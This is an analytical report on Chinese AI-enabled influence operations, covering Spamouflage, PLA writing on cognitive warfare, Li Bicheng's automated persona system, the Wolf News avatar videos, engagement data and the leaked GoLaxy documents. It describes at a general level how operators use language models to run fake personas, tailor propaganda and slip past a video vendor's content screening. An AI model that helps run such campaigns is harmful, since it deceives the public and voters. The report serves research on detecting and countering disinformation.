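# Chinese AI-enabled influence operations: Spamouflage, Taiwan's elections and cognitive warfare

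## The campaigns, their operators and Chinese military writing on cognitive warfare

An influence operation is a coordinated, deceptive effort to shape what a target audience believes or does. Operators usually disguise who is speaking by inventing people or news outlets and hiding who pays for them. These invented identities are called personas, and people, software or both may run them. The best-known operation aligned with the Chinese state is Spamouflage, a large network of fake accounts that the research company Graphika named in 2019. Google calls it Dragonbridge and Microsoft calls it Storm-1376.

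According to *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a German Marshall Fund study of the Chinese firms that sell opinion management, networks of this type have tried to discredit protesters in Hong Kong, drown out news of protests inside China, harass dissidents and sway Taiwanese elections. DFRLab's *Trends in China's US election interference illustrate its longer game* (2024) describes a change of tactics, in which some operators have posed as ordinary Americans to exploit divisive social issues.

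In August 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, linked Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. The accompanying removal was reportedly Meta's largest and its seventh of a Chinese operation in six years, according to a newsletter from RAND, an American research organisation. Meta's attribution is to individuals and does not identify the office that gave them orders.

Taiwan is a main target because the Chinese Communist Party claims the island and would prefer to gain it without a war. The party therefore wants elections there to favour politicians it regards as more open to unification (Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, *The Rise of Generative AI and the Coming Era of Social Media*, 2023). Two parties dominate Taiwanese politics. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which has held the presidency since 2016, treats Taiwan as already sovereign and rejects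 Beijing's claim. The Kuomintang (KMT), which ruled China until it lost the civil war in 1949, favours dialogue and closer economic ties with the mainland. Beijing refuses official dialogue with DPP governments.

Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, lets operators make avatar anchors, cloned voices and deepfakes. An avatar anchor is a synthetic news presenter, made with commercial software, that reads out a typed script and falsely suggests that a newsroom produced it. The anchor need not resemble anyone, so no real person is in a position to disown it. A cloned voice imitates a particular person. The software learns from a recording and then speaks whatever text the operator supplies. A deepfake of a real person does the same with face and body, as in the 2022 video in which Ukraine's President Zelenskyy seemed to tell Ukrainian troops to surrender.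 As the person depicted, Zelenskyy could disown that video.

### From the three warfares to cognitive domain operations

Chinese military researchers publish more theories of online persuasion than police officers do, and their articles are the fullest open evidence of how people inside the Chinese state would like to use AI in influence operations. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed wing of the Chinese Communist Party, and its first duty is to keep the party in power, which explains why it takes such an interest in social media. The Arab Spring of the early 2010s, when protesters organised on American platforms and brought down authoritarian governments, alarmed both Chinese officers and party officials.

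The PLA's older framework, the "three warfares", dates from the mid-2000s. Public opinion warfare is the contest over what audiences at home and abroad think of a conflict. Psychological warfare targets the enemy's morale and will to fight. Legal warfare uses legal argument to justify one's own conduct and restrict the opponent's. Social media manipulation fell mostly under public opinion warfare, as a branch PLA authors called "online public opinion warfare".

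Since the late 2010s a newer term, "cognitive domain operations", has largely taken over. It refers to actions that aim to affect how an opponent's leaders, troops and public perceive, think and decide. *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2024), testimony to a US congressional commission, traces the reasoning behind the term to a division of war into physical, information and cognitive domains. On this reasoning, a modern war can end before either side is exhausted if the adversary decides to give up. That decision is psychological, so a side that can bring it about can win with little destruction.

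The Japanese defence researcher Naganuma finds the same ambition in articles from the military newspaper *PLA Daily* (*中国人民解放軍が想定する認知域作戦の特徴*, 2025). The articles' writers describe a contest, waged in both peace and war, in which one side selects, processes and delivers information to change the other's judgement. They see submission without fighting as the ideal outcome, followed by certain victory after a little fighting.

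The new concept updates the three warfares for an age of AI and is broader than they were. Beauchamp-Mustafaga lists four strands in PLA writing: "reading the brain" (understanding how others think), "controlling the brain" (influencing them), "resembling the brain" (designing computers modeled on the brain) and "strengthening the brain" (improving one's own side's performance). Only "controlling the brain" is directly about influence, and some writers use even that term with directed-energy weapons in mind. An article on the cognitive domain may therefore have nothing to do with fake accounts.

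The vocabulary is also unsettled. Some writers use "cognitive warfare" and "cognitive domain operations" as synonyms within a single article. The PLA's official dictionary dates from 2011, before these terms became popular. The 2020 edition of a standard National Defense University textbook lists space, networks, the deep sea, the polar regions, biology and intelligence as the new domains of war, but does not mention cognition. Naganuma points out that China's 2019 defence white paper does not discuss the subject either. Outside the military, the party leadership of China's state broadcaster called in October 2023 for a stronger ability to win "cognitive warfare", which Naganuma describes as a rare public use of the phrase by a party or government body.

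### Li Bicheng's automated system

The most concrete plan comes from Li Bicheng, who spent a career in PLA research institutes and is now a professor at Huaqiao University. Li no longer claims a military affiliation but still writes with PLA co-authors and receives PLA funding. In October 2024 RAND published a 183-page study of Li, *Dr. Li Bicheng*. RAND's researchers read more than 220 of Li's articles in Chinese and over 20 in English, according to *Chinese Military Aims to Use AI to Boost Disinformation Campaigns* (Yang, 2024).

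By 2016, Li was designing a system for "online public opinion struggle". In 2019, Li wrote an article with a researcher from Base 311, the only PLA unit known to specialise in influence operations. They argued that existing automated posts took no account of their supposed authors' personality, occupation or age, so the posts lacked individuality and were easy to spot and delete.

Li's remedy was a set of software agents that would each behave like a particular person. An agent would receive a reading of current opinion and orders from a command centre. It would then choose a text generator to fit the topic, style and emotional tone in those orders, adjust its timing and method to the state of the debate, publish in keeping with its own habits, and coordinate with the other agents. Around this Li set out a procedure for a whole campaign, in six steps:

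1. Find and collect the key information.
2. Prepare and choose the media that will carry the message.
3. Produce content to suit each platform.
4. Settle the timing, the mode of delivery and the order of moves.
5. Push the material from many sources at once, so that it forms "hot spots".
6. Shape the wider environment and extend the influence.

The Washington Times (2024), in the fullest press account of the RAND study, describes how the system works. It mines data, monitors online opinion and tries to block "enemy" content. It then produces "ammunition" by combining images and video and, where useful, synthesising a target's voice against a chosen background. It distributes this material through text messages, email, forums, messaging apps, microblogs, Facebook and X. An "online public opinion struggle command and control center" directs the whole process. Software does most of the work,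 with people overseeing it.

Saving labour was one of AI's main attractions. China has long used paid commentators, known as the 50 Cent Army after their alleged fee per post, and in 2023 Li still judged artificial posting inefficient and dependent on human workers. PLA researchers also complain that they have too few people who know foreign languages and understand other cultures. Translation software can supply the words, but jokes, cultural references and regional expressions are harder. Marcellino and colleagues attribute the gap partly to China's censorship, because the firewall that blocks foreign platforms also limits how well Chinese operators understand the societies they want to influence. In 2026 Ohlberg found the same shortage of such people among commercial firms.

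Taiwan is an unusual case because operators and audience share a written language. Operators have sometimes given themselves away by posting in the mainland's simplified characters instead of the traditional ones Taiwanese readers use. A model fine-tuned on Taiwanese social media could avoid that mistake and probably many subtler ones.

RAND's 2024 study argued that existing language models were sufficient to run Li's design and that China probably had the capacity to build it. This is most convincing for the third step, writing varied and plausible posts, which was Li's original difficulty. RAND's 2023 paper is more tentative about timing, delivery and coordination, saying only that language models may help. It gives no assurance that the last step would succeed, because readers have to care about the content, however good it is. Chinese researchers have been building a simulated "supernetwork"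 to test whether generated posts move opinion in the intended direction. This is sensible engineering, but simulated results are weak evidence of how Taiwanese voters would respond.

### What the writers expect of generative AI, and what they fear

PLA authors seem to have ignored ChatGPT until March 2023, some four months after its release, but then wrote about it a great deal, mostly as a better way to do familiar things. Beauchamp-Mustafaga surveyed this early writing. In April 2023 researchers at an institute that supplies command systems to the PLA predicted that social bots with their own personalities and positions would reply to other users, hold long conversations and be harder to detect than human commentators. In June a group writing in *Military Digest* argued that the technology would make offensive operations more covert and easier to blend into daily life. They also proposed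 "precision cognitive attacks", which would use personal data to tailor a message to a small group or a single reader, and deliberately creating "information cocoons" to split a society into small, closed groups.

Another author wrote in July 2023 that generative AI could forge a politician's appearance, voice and expressions. This fits an older PLA interest in "public opinion decapitation", which means destroying popular support for an enemy's leadership. Hu Xiaofeng, a prominent PLA researcher, expected fake news, fake emails and the imitation of individual writing styles.

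In 2018, well before ChatGPT, researchers at Base 311 published what RAND's analysts read as a how-to guide for manipulating Facebook. It recommends joining existing communities, chatting about harmless subjects without attracting attention, and introducing the political message only when the moment is right. This is slow and expensive for a human operator, but a language model could keep up thousands of such friendships at once. Marcellino and colleagues therefore worry more about how plausible the messenger seems than about how well the message is written.

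Chinese military writing also expresses doubts about generative AI. Hu warned in *PLA Daily* that it should be neither underestimated nor overestimated, and cited problems with training data and trust. Others wrote that full military application looked fairly distant, or that the models invent facts and handle puns and historical allusions poorly.

Much of the military writing is about defence. Authors fear that models trained on Western data carry Western values and will quietly pass them on to Chinese users. Many believe that the United States is building, or already using, AI to undermine party rule; a July 2023 article described an American "influence machine" that combines generated content with personal targeting. Press reports of real covert American campaigns on social media reinforce this belief. Several authors also use it to justify Chinese bots, which they present as a reply to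 Western attacks. Civilian scholars make similar arguments. *Cognitive Warfare in Great Power Competition* (Wang and Ding, 2026) describes cognitive warfare as an instrument of Western strategy against China and calls for a Chinese system in response.

Another fear is that a language model used by the party's own operators may produce something the party cannot accept. Chinese experts reported that when they asked ChatGPT where COVID-19 came from, it answered "China". Covert accounts abroad have mostly kept to the party's domestic talking points, and an official who lets a model generate text without restrictions takes a personal risk. The alternative is to train a politically reliable model, which would probably perform somewhat worse.

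An analyst writing in War on the Rocks counted 967 *PLA Daily* articles touching on AI in 2018 and 2,513 in 2025. The number asserting that human commanders have final authority over AI-enabled operations rose from 45 to 153 over the same period. In April 2026 the newspaper called AI a "core engine" reshaping warfare and urged faster adoption, Liu reported in the *South China Morning Post*. In another 2026 report, Liu described the newspaper's warning that AI "sycophancy", or telling users what they want to hear, posed a "severe threat" to military decisions.

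Little of this writing concerns fake accounts. *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan* (Takagi, 2026) analysed the newspaper's theoretical essays from 2023 and 2024 and found that their discussion of AI was mainly about situational awareness, decision support and unmanned weapons. Their discussion of cognitive operations was mostly about mass persuasion. Takagi judges that the most ambitious ideas, such as directly manipulating an enemy's senior decision-makers, "remain largely theoretical".

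### From articles to operations

None of these texts is an order, a budget or a log of an operation. Beauchamp-Mustafaga, who has probably read more of them than anyone else writing in English, testified in February 2024 that there was "no direct evidence" that the PLA had adopted generative AI for online influence. He offered three possible explanations: the PLA may have a programme that open sources don't reveal, it may be slow to adopt the technology, or it may have decided that the technology was not worth pursuing. Researchers in the branch of the PLA that would have supported the work had published rather little on the subject, which is weak evidence against a hidden programme.

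Base 311 provides the closest link between Chinese military writing and actual operations. In 2018 its researchers published a call for faster work on voice synthesis, online sentiment analysis and propaganda for real-time release on social platforms, and they named platforms popular in Taiwan. That year Taiwan's government accused the PLA of using fake accounts to interfere in its November elections. The timing hints at a connection, and Li's article with a Base 311 co-author followed within months. But Taipei published no specific evidence for the accusation, and the episode predates generative AI by four years.

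Later evidence makes military adoption more plausible but does not confirm it. *Artificial Eyes*, a June 2025 report by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, concludes that the PLA has likely bought generative AI for intelligence work, so published interest in that related field seems to have led to purchases. Ohlberg could establish much less about influence operations because military units seldom disclose what they buy, although several opinion-management firms, including GoLaxy, have listed military clients. Fully autonomous systems appeared to be mostly in testing in 2026, and most products still depended on human operators.

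Brendan Mulvaney, who directs the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, argues more strongly that the PLA is already trying to shape the "cognitive battlefield" before any shooting starts. But his study, as reported by The Washington Times (2025), also counts military activity around Taiwan as information warfare, so one can accept his claim without learning anything about AI-written posts. The Italian institute T.wai (2026), drawing on RAND, regards China's capabilities in cognitive modelling as uncertain and possibly limited.

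The number of articles is also a poor guide. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found that two of the more forward-looking groups of authors had published the same text twice under different titles. Writers also have reasons to follow fashion. The testimony suggests that officials may keep paying for ineffective influence work because they think Xi Jinping wants it, and military academics probably feel the same pressure.

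Chinese officials say they oppose the use of AI for disinformation, as Yang notes, which contradicts the programme that RAND reconstructs. One of the articles, from 2022, says that China "must have the courage to use social bots" against hostile opinion abroad. According to the US Defense Department, Beijing regards operations against what it sees as foreign subversion as defensive. An official who holds that view could condemn disinformation and approve of the bots without feeling any contradiction. Outsiders cannot determine from these statements whether a given network belongs to the state.

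The articles and the campaign differ most in who was behind them. Soldiers and military academics wrote the articles, while Meta tied Spamouflage to people associated with the police. Press accounts have blurred this difference. The Washington Times, for example, wrote in 2024 that the PLA had been caught using ChatGPT with Spamouflage, which does not fit Meta's attribution. The PLA is only one of several bodies that probably run influence operations, alongside the party's propaganda and united front departments, the foreign ministry, the internet regulator and the ministries of public security and state security. Some of them may share tools or read each other's research, but Li's articles cannot show that the police adopted Li's design.

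Known police practice looks rather different from that design. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose status reports covered "cyber special operations" at home and abroad. The operations used AI models, especially Chinese ones that the operators ran on their own machines, but they also employed at least hundreds of staff.

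## What the published posts show: the Wolf News anchors and the record of low engagement

In late 2022, Graphika analysts following Spamouflage on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube found two English-language videos in a format they had not seen the network use. *Deepfake It Till You Make It*, their February 2023 report, explains how they worked out what the videos were.

Most of the material was typical of Spamouflage. Each video lasted one and a half to three minutes and combined stock pictures, clips from real news broadcasts and a robotic voice-over favourable to the Chinese Communist Party. One accused the US government of meeting gun violence with "hypocritical repetition of empty rhetoric". The other called for China and the United States to cooperate in reviving the world economy. The new element was the presenters, a man and a woman who read the news for an outlet called Wolf News. As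 far as the analysts could tell, the outlet existed only as a name and a logo with a wolf's silhouette.

They first took the presenters for paid actors, a sensible guess because an unconnected operation in Pakistan had used commercial script readers for fake news reports. They then ran a reverse image search, which finds other places where a picture appears online. It turned up the same two faces in English, Arabic, Romanian and Spanish advertisements that had nothing to do with China. The woman promoted an Indian consulting company. The man, selling freight services, introduced himself as "Mr. Cruise" and said he was an avatar. All the advertisements were made with software sold by Synthesia, a London company, whose website listed both faces among its stock presenters as "Anna" and "Jason".

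Subscriptions started at $30 a month, and the software could produce a video in minutes. Synthesia's website said that "political, sexual, personal, criminal and discriminatory content is not tolerated or approved" and that all content went through internal screening, but the Wolf News videos got through. According to Popular Science's *This fictitious news show is entirely produced by AI and deepfakes*, the company's chief executive, Victor Riparbelli, took full responsibility and said Synthesia had banned the subscribers. The company had four people monitoring content, and propaganda is harder to flag than hate speech or explicit material because a script about economic cooperation, for example, would not look odd in a corporate training video.

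Graphika's analysts said they had not previously seen a state-aligned operation use video of AI-generated fictitious people. Earlier influence operations had used profile pictures with AI-generated faces and misleadingly edited video of real people. Synthesia modelled its avatars on real actors, but the Wolf News newsreaders were fictitious. Within weeks, unidentified operators had copied the method, using the same tools to make videos aimed at Burkina Faso.

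The Spamouflage operators had bought a cheaper way to make videos, but none of those the analysts identified passed 300 views. The scripts had grammatical errors throughout, and the operation relied on its own fake personas to share the videos. Jack Stubbs, Graphika's vice president of intelligence, told the AFP news agency, in remarks carried by HKFP, that the videos were "much the same" as the network's older political spam.

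### How researchers measure engagement

View counts are easy to obtain but can mislead, because they do not distinguish real people from the operation's own accounts. Follower counts can also mislead, because followers can be bought. Replies and shares are better evidence of engagement, provided that someone checks who posted them. For example, DFRLab's *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* (2026) describes a Facebook post with more than 300 shares, all from fake profiles in the same network. Analysts look for accounts that post identical text, promote the same hashtags or come from countries the campaign is not addressing.

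To compare operations, many researchers use the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo proposed in 2020 while working at Graphika. Nimmo later led threat intelligence at Meta and then joined OpenAI. The scale rates an operation by how far its content travels, as Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, defines it:

1. The content spreads within one community on one platform.
2. It spreads within one community on several platforms, or through several communities on one platform.
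3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media amplify it.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

The scale needs only public data, so a researcher can apply it on the day of discovery. It doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind or behaviour, which is much harder to find out. It also doesn't account for audience size, so a video with a million views on a single platform rates no higher than Category Two unless journalists or prominent people pick it up.

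*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a 2026 conference paper, raises a different objection, that the scale suits operations meant to go viral but misses those that work through personal relationships or membership of a small community. Anthropic had made the same point in April 2025, after finding a commercial operation that used its Claude models to run political personas for clients. The objection applies to China too, since Base 311's guide to Facebook recommended this slower approach.

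### The record from 2022 to 2026

Google publishes the longest series of figures. The two full years below are no longer current, but they provide a baseline. The 2022 figures come from Google's *Over 50,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity disrupted in 2022*, and the 2023 figures come from Butler (2024), *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024*.

| Dragonbridge on YouTube | 2022 | 2023 |
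|---|---|---|
| Channels disabled | 53,177 | over 57,000 |
| Channels with no subscribers | 58% | 80% |
| Videos with no views | 42% | 30% |
| Videos with fewer than 100 views | 83% | over 65% |

More channels had no subscribers in 2023, but the share of videos with at least 100 views rose from 17% to perhaps a third. That rise is weak evidence of a growing audience, because Butler attributes almost all the engagement to other Dragonbridge accounts. Most of the network's output was filler with no political message, such as clips of animals, food and sport, so the percentages are a poor guide to how the political videos performed. Butler says AI-generated images and video had not brought significantly more engagement from real viewers.

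Meta's figures from August 2023 show that follower counts can mislead. *Q2 2023 Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues, 2023) lists 7,704 Facebook accounts and 954 Pages, which together had about 560,000 followers. The operators had probably bought the Pages from spammers, along with fake followers from Vietnam, Bangladesh and Brazil, countries the campaign was not trying to reach. Fewer than ten accounts had joined its Facebook groups. DW's *Meta uncovers world's 'largest' spam campaign to boost China* quotes Nimmo calling the campaign the largest known covert influence operation in the world, "though unsuccessful".

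Google is still removing channels in large numbers. Its *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) records that between April and June 2026 it removed 9,173 YouTube channels from the main China-linked network it tracks, up from about 7,700 in the same months of 2025, according to Notebookcheck's *Google removes nearly 11,000 YouTube channels tied to influence campaigns*. Both figures are below the 2023 average of roughly 14,000 a quarter, if Google is still counting the same network in the same way. The bulletin doesn't give view or subscriber counts, and the rise in removals since 2025 may reflect better detection as much as more activity by the operators.

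The broadest recent review of engagement is *Cheap Tricks* by Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), which covers Russian, Chinese and pro-Indian campaigns. They conclude that AI has made operations faster and larger, but that quality has stayed low and organic reach limited. In *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online*, the trade site VPN Central reports a similar finding from the company Two Six Technologies, that a typical fake account drew one engagement for every 3 to 50 posts.

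The Tibetan case of April 2026 comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. DFRLab found 90 Facebook profiles and 13 Instagram accounts attacking the Tibetan exile government and its leader, Penpa Tsering, before the parliamentary election. Some of the profiles had attacked him in July 2022 with cruder pictures, probably made before the operators had access to AI. The pictures were better in 2026, but virtually none of the posts attracted a real response, though one in a Tibetan group started an active discussion.

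Operators' own figures also suggest low engagement. OpenAI reports that the ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement recorded one unit making more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments. Even those may not have reached the public, since the Tibetan network could produce 300 shares by itself.

### The exceptions

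The best-known exception dates from the 2024 US presidential campaign. Graphika's *The #Americans* (2024) identified 15 Spamouflage accounts on X and one on TikTok that posed as disillusioned Americans or as activists. The operators put some effort into the personas, and one supposed peace campaigner explained three weeks of silence as a relapse of depression. But another account, supposedly a journalism student, posted a line of Chinese about a utility bill. In a community called "NO WAR", 11 of the 25 members were accounts from the same set. These personas gained no significant following.

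A fake conservative news outlet called Harlan Report did much better. One of its TikTok videos, which mocked President Biden, reached 1.5 million views before its removal, according to Michigan Public (2024). It was Spamouflage's most successful known post of that campaign. The account's supposed owner was first a New York veteran, then a 29-year-old Trump supporter, then a 31-year-old influencer in Florida. AI's known role was small. The persona had used a probably AI-generated face as a profile picture, but its videos were short clips of real American news footage with a caption on top, and that footage accounted for most of the successful video's appeal.

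ABC17 News described such operations as "a numbers game", in which more accounts and more posts improve the odds that something goes viral. On that view, low average engagement is expected, because only an occasional post succeeds. That is a fair point, but one large hit among so many failures is a weak result, and American viewers who laughed at Biden may have learned nothing that served Beijing.

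Shadow Play, a group of at least 30 YouTube channels that Sadek and Fulde-Hardy treat separately from Spamouflage, had larger numbers, with 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Its videos, narrated by AI voices, praised Chinese technology and predicted American decline. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy still judge that the channels failed to gain organic engagement, because some videos had no comments and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts. This is good evidence that few viewers cared enough to reply, but weaker evidence that nobody watched, since many people watch YouTube without commenting.

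Smaller outliers appeared in 2025. In *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, The Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived*, Cook lists TikTok videos with 25,000 likes and a Bluesky account, supposedly run by American veterans, with more than 11,000 followers. A ChatGPT user in a China-linked network had generated the account's logo. OpenAI still rated the Chinese operations it exposed that summer at only 2 or 3 on the Breakout Scale.

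In July 2026, *Pundit by Prompt* (Sadek and Turner, 2026) described more than 300 accounts and channels featuring invented AI commentators or deepfakes of well-known ones. Real users subscribed and asked the avatars questions, even though most of the YouTube videos carried a label disclosing the use of AI. The commentary repeatedly criticized the West and praised China, but this may not be a Chinese operation. Sadek and Turner could not identify the operators or confirm that they were connected, and some may just want advertising money. The case still shows that synthetic presenters can attract an audience, so the format alone cannot explain why Wolf News failed.

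### Why so few people respond

Bad writing probably still loses Dragonbridge some readers, but better content has not been enough to win it an audience. In 2022 Google found mispronunciations, garbled audio and even a video with "Lorem Ipsum" placeholder text still in it, and thought low quality a likely reason for the lack of an audience. Language models and image generators should have removed much of that problem by now, yet the Tibetan network's pictures improved without any gain in reach. Dragonbridge also tried human narrators, talk shows and cookery tips in 2022, and these did not attract an organic audience either.

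A better explanation is that hardly anyone follows the accounts. Dragonbridge bought its Google accounts in bulk, and Meta's takedown showed that it did the same on Facebook. Before Wolf News, Graphika's *Spamouflage Breakout* had already reported that the network's impact came mainly from a few carefully developed personas rather than the hundreds of disposable accounts around them.

In a Russian case from February 2026, OpenAI banned a user linked to Rybar, a network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The user had generated seven tweets from one prompt, and OpenAI's investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most successful tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Because the texts came from a single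 batch, OpenAI concluded that follower numbers probably mattered more than the use of AI.

Six tweets are a small sample, their wording varied, and they were not randomly assigned to accounts. The larger account also drew about one view for every four followers, against one for every fifteen at the smaller, so follower count alone does not explain the difference in views. The lesson that applies most safely to Spamouflage is that competent text from an account with few followers is likely to get little attention, whichever government it benefits. Rybar's success is harder to generalize, because it had built up an audience that Chinese networks have seldom had. The finding also applies less well to TikTok, where Harlan Report had its hit, because TikTok recommends videos to people who do not follow the account.

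Some operators seem to be trying to reach people through influencers who already have an audience. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage a real influencer to criticise the United States. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the wider campaign, which attacked data centres and tariffs, achieved almost nothing.

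Fast removal makes it harder to build a following. Nimmo and colleagues think that Meta's automated deletions pushed Spamouflage towards small forums, from which it tried to spread links back to the large platforms. Removal also distorts the statistics, since a channel that Google closes within days has little time to gain subscribers. But removal cannot fully explain the low engagement, because some of the Facebook profiles in the Tibetan campaign had survived since at least July 2022 and still had no audience.

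Staff incentives may also play a part. Meta's investigators saw clusters of accounts keep office hours, with breaks for lunch and supper, and hundreds of accounts post the same "personal" comment, occasionally with a serial number still attached. WEKU (2025) reports that operators have also used ChatGPT to write performance reviews describing their work for their bosses. This fits an organisation that counts posts, where AI would help staff meet a quota even if nobody read the results. No published document sets out how managers reward posts, so the link to pay or promotion remains an inference. Unlike the other causes, it would explain why the network has kept going for years in a form that plainly fails to persuade.

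### Operations and effects that view counts miss

The record covers only operations that someone has detected and attributed. Analysts found Wolf News because they were already watching Spamouflage accounts, and they recognised the fake American accounts partly because those accounts regularly shared the network's cartoons. A careful operator who avoided old accounts and recycled material would be much harder to find. Internal documents from the company GoLaxy describe ambitions of this kind, but as of November 2025 Sadek and Fulde-Hardy had seen no compelling evidence of a campaign that matched them. A hidden operation with millions of real followers is fairly unlikely, because popularity attracts scrutiny. A few hundred patiently run personas in private groups could escape notice for a long time, and their view counts would be tiny even if they worked.

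Engagement is also the wrong measure when the aim is to silence someone. The police-linked ChatGPT user described flooding conversations critical of the party with irrelevant posts, a tactic that needs many posts but hardly any readers. The same user claimed that operators had created dozens of accounts imitating the dissident Hui Bo, so that people who searched for Hui on X would find the fakes. OpenAI's investigators found impostors at the top of the search results. X had also restricted the real account, but the investigators could not confirm that the operation's false complaints were the cause.

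In June and July 2026, Spamouflage took a more targeted approach, circulating doctored flyers and false information about an event held by the human rights group Safeguard Defenders and about Tibetan and Uyghur protests in the United States and Europe. *Save the Date for Spamouflage* (Fulde-Hardy, 2026) describes these as likely attempts to disrupt the events or keep people away. A false flyer can do that even if only a few dozen people see it, provided they were planning to attend.

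## What internal records show: the GoLaxy documents and a police-linked ChatGPT account

Researchers who study published posts have to infer who made them and why. More direct evidence comes from 399 pages of documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing data company, and from the prompts of a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. These records contain far more about plans, staff and tools than the posts do, but their writers were describing their own work to customers or superiors and so had good reason to exaggerate.

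### How the GoLaxy documents became public

GoLaxy, or Zhongke Tianji in Chinese, grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences and sells software that monitors public opinion online. In April 2025 Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official now at Vanderbilt University, received a link to some of the company's files. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, he first took them for spam, then pasted passages into a language model and realised they had been leaked. He turned to Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who speaks Mandarin and has lived in Taiwan. Benson was at first "very skeptical".

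The link came from a security researcher, according to Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025). The original leaker appears to have been an employee unhappy with pay and working conditions, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). Someone with a grudge might pick out the most embarrassing files, but forgery is unlikely, because former American officials told the newspaper that US spy agencies had information confirming GoLaxy's work for Chinese intelligence.

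In August 2025 Goldstein and Benson described their findings in an essay for the same newspaper, which The Salt Lake Tribune also published as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act*. Anyone can read the files in *The GoLaxy Documents*, Goldstein and Benson's online archive at Vanderbilt.

They argue that GoLaxy has removed the need for a great deal of human labour to produce persuasive propaganda. Russian operators in 2016 and 2020 aimed generic messages at huge audiences and probably had little effect. GoLaxy's software mines social media to build a psychological profile of a person, generates messages to suit that person's values and vulnerabilities, and uses a persona to carry on what looks like an ordinary conversation. Benson says in Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* (2025) that the old limits of cost, scale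 and labour "no longer apply". If that is right, Spamouflage's poor record is a bad guide to the future, because Chinese operators are about to abandon the method that produced it.

### The four parts of GoPro

GoLaxy calls its "Smart Propaganda System" GoPro (unrelated to the camera maker). The main description of it comes from pitch materials that GoLaxy's staff apparently prepared for senior leaders of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, analysed the materials, and The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises its findings.

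The system first collects the day's political events from many platforms, measures how much attention each narrative is getting, and rates the stance of major media outlets and accounts. The company claims to take in 1.8 million WeChat articles and four million X posts a day, but only 10,000 Facebook posts. The system then targets the people whose opinions matter most in a given debate. A third component drafts text, rewrites it in several styles, checks it against source material and assembles longer pieces for a particular audience. Finally, a central dashboard distributes the results through hundreds of fake accounts on X, Facebook, Telegram and elsewhere, which publish, comment and repost automatically. This sequence is close to the one Li Bicheng had proposed for the military.

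GoLaxy uses Hong Kong as an example of how it picks targets. The company claims that around the time of the 2020 national security law, which cracked down on dissent in the city, it narrowed 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users to about 3,000 key actors, and then to just over 100 opinion leaders. A fairly small team can follow 100 people closely and answer what they write, which no team could do with 180,000. GoLaxy credits the selection to more than ten years of experience in intelligence analysis, which gives outsiders no method to check.

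It is less certain what the company did with the list. The Salt Lake Tribune essay describes GoLaxy "correcting" unwelcome opinions through a large number of fake profiles, and The New York Times reports that the company spread narratives playing down dissent. Neither gives a count of replies or of people who changed their minds.

### The Taiwan files

The Taiwan database is larger and more political. The Taipei Times (2026) reported in March that it holds detailed files on the careers, homes, education and religion of 170 politicians, including President William Lai. It also covers 75 parties, 1,478 companies, about 13,000 religious groups and nearly 24,000 civic organisations. A "knowledge graph", a database of how these people and groups connect, records each party's attitude toward China. A user could search it for politicians in the DPP's camp who are organising anti-China campaigns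 in a particular place, or for figures on the KMT's side who hold key positions in the political system.

GoLaxy also claims to have about 23 million household registration records "from closed sources". That number is close to Taiwan's entire population, which is consistent with either a stolen copy of the national register or a round figure used to sell the product.

The clearest example of GoLaxy's finished work is a weekly report on Taiwanese opinion for 25 November to 1 December 2023, six weeks before the presidential election. It covered 634,448 posts and replies, or about 90,000 a day. The report compared the three main parties' narratives, noted when particular candidates suddenly got more coverage, and assessed how attacks on two vice-presidential candidates swayed voters. Much of this resembled a campaign consultant's work, but in December 2023 GoLaxy also recommended messages that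 it or others could use to exploit divisions among Taiwanese voters. The New York Times could not establish from the documents whether GoPro ever generated and distributed such messages automatically.

Two other projects suggest more personal work. One was to collect at least 50,000 news articles and sort the people in them into hardliners, friends, swing figures and neutrals, with at least 1,000 key people in each group. The other concerned at least 100 personas that would communicate in Mandarin, Hoklo (commonly called Taiwanese) and English through text, photographs, audio and video. According to the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, cited by the Taipei Times (2025), GoLaxy studies a person's values and dialect, then invents a character with similar traits. The March report treats the 100 personas as already in existence, but The Online Citizen describes a plan. It is safer to treat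 them as planned, because they were to perform in about ten scripted scenarios, which sounds more like a trial than a campaign.

### Testing the claims

Goldstein and Benson acknowledge that the documents give no specific examples of conversations between AI personas and real people, so their most important claim rests on GoLaxy's description of its own product. Some of the company's claims are too vague to test, such as its boast that GoPro "has already produced certain political effects in relevant state departments". James Mulvenon, who has studied Chinese information operations, told The New York Times that GoLaxy was "incredibly important" but doubted whether the Chinese could do everything they promised.

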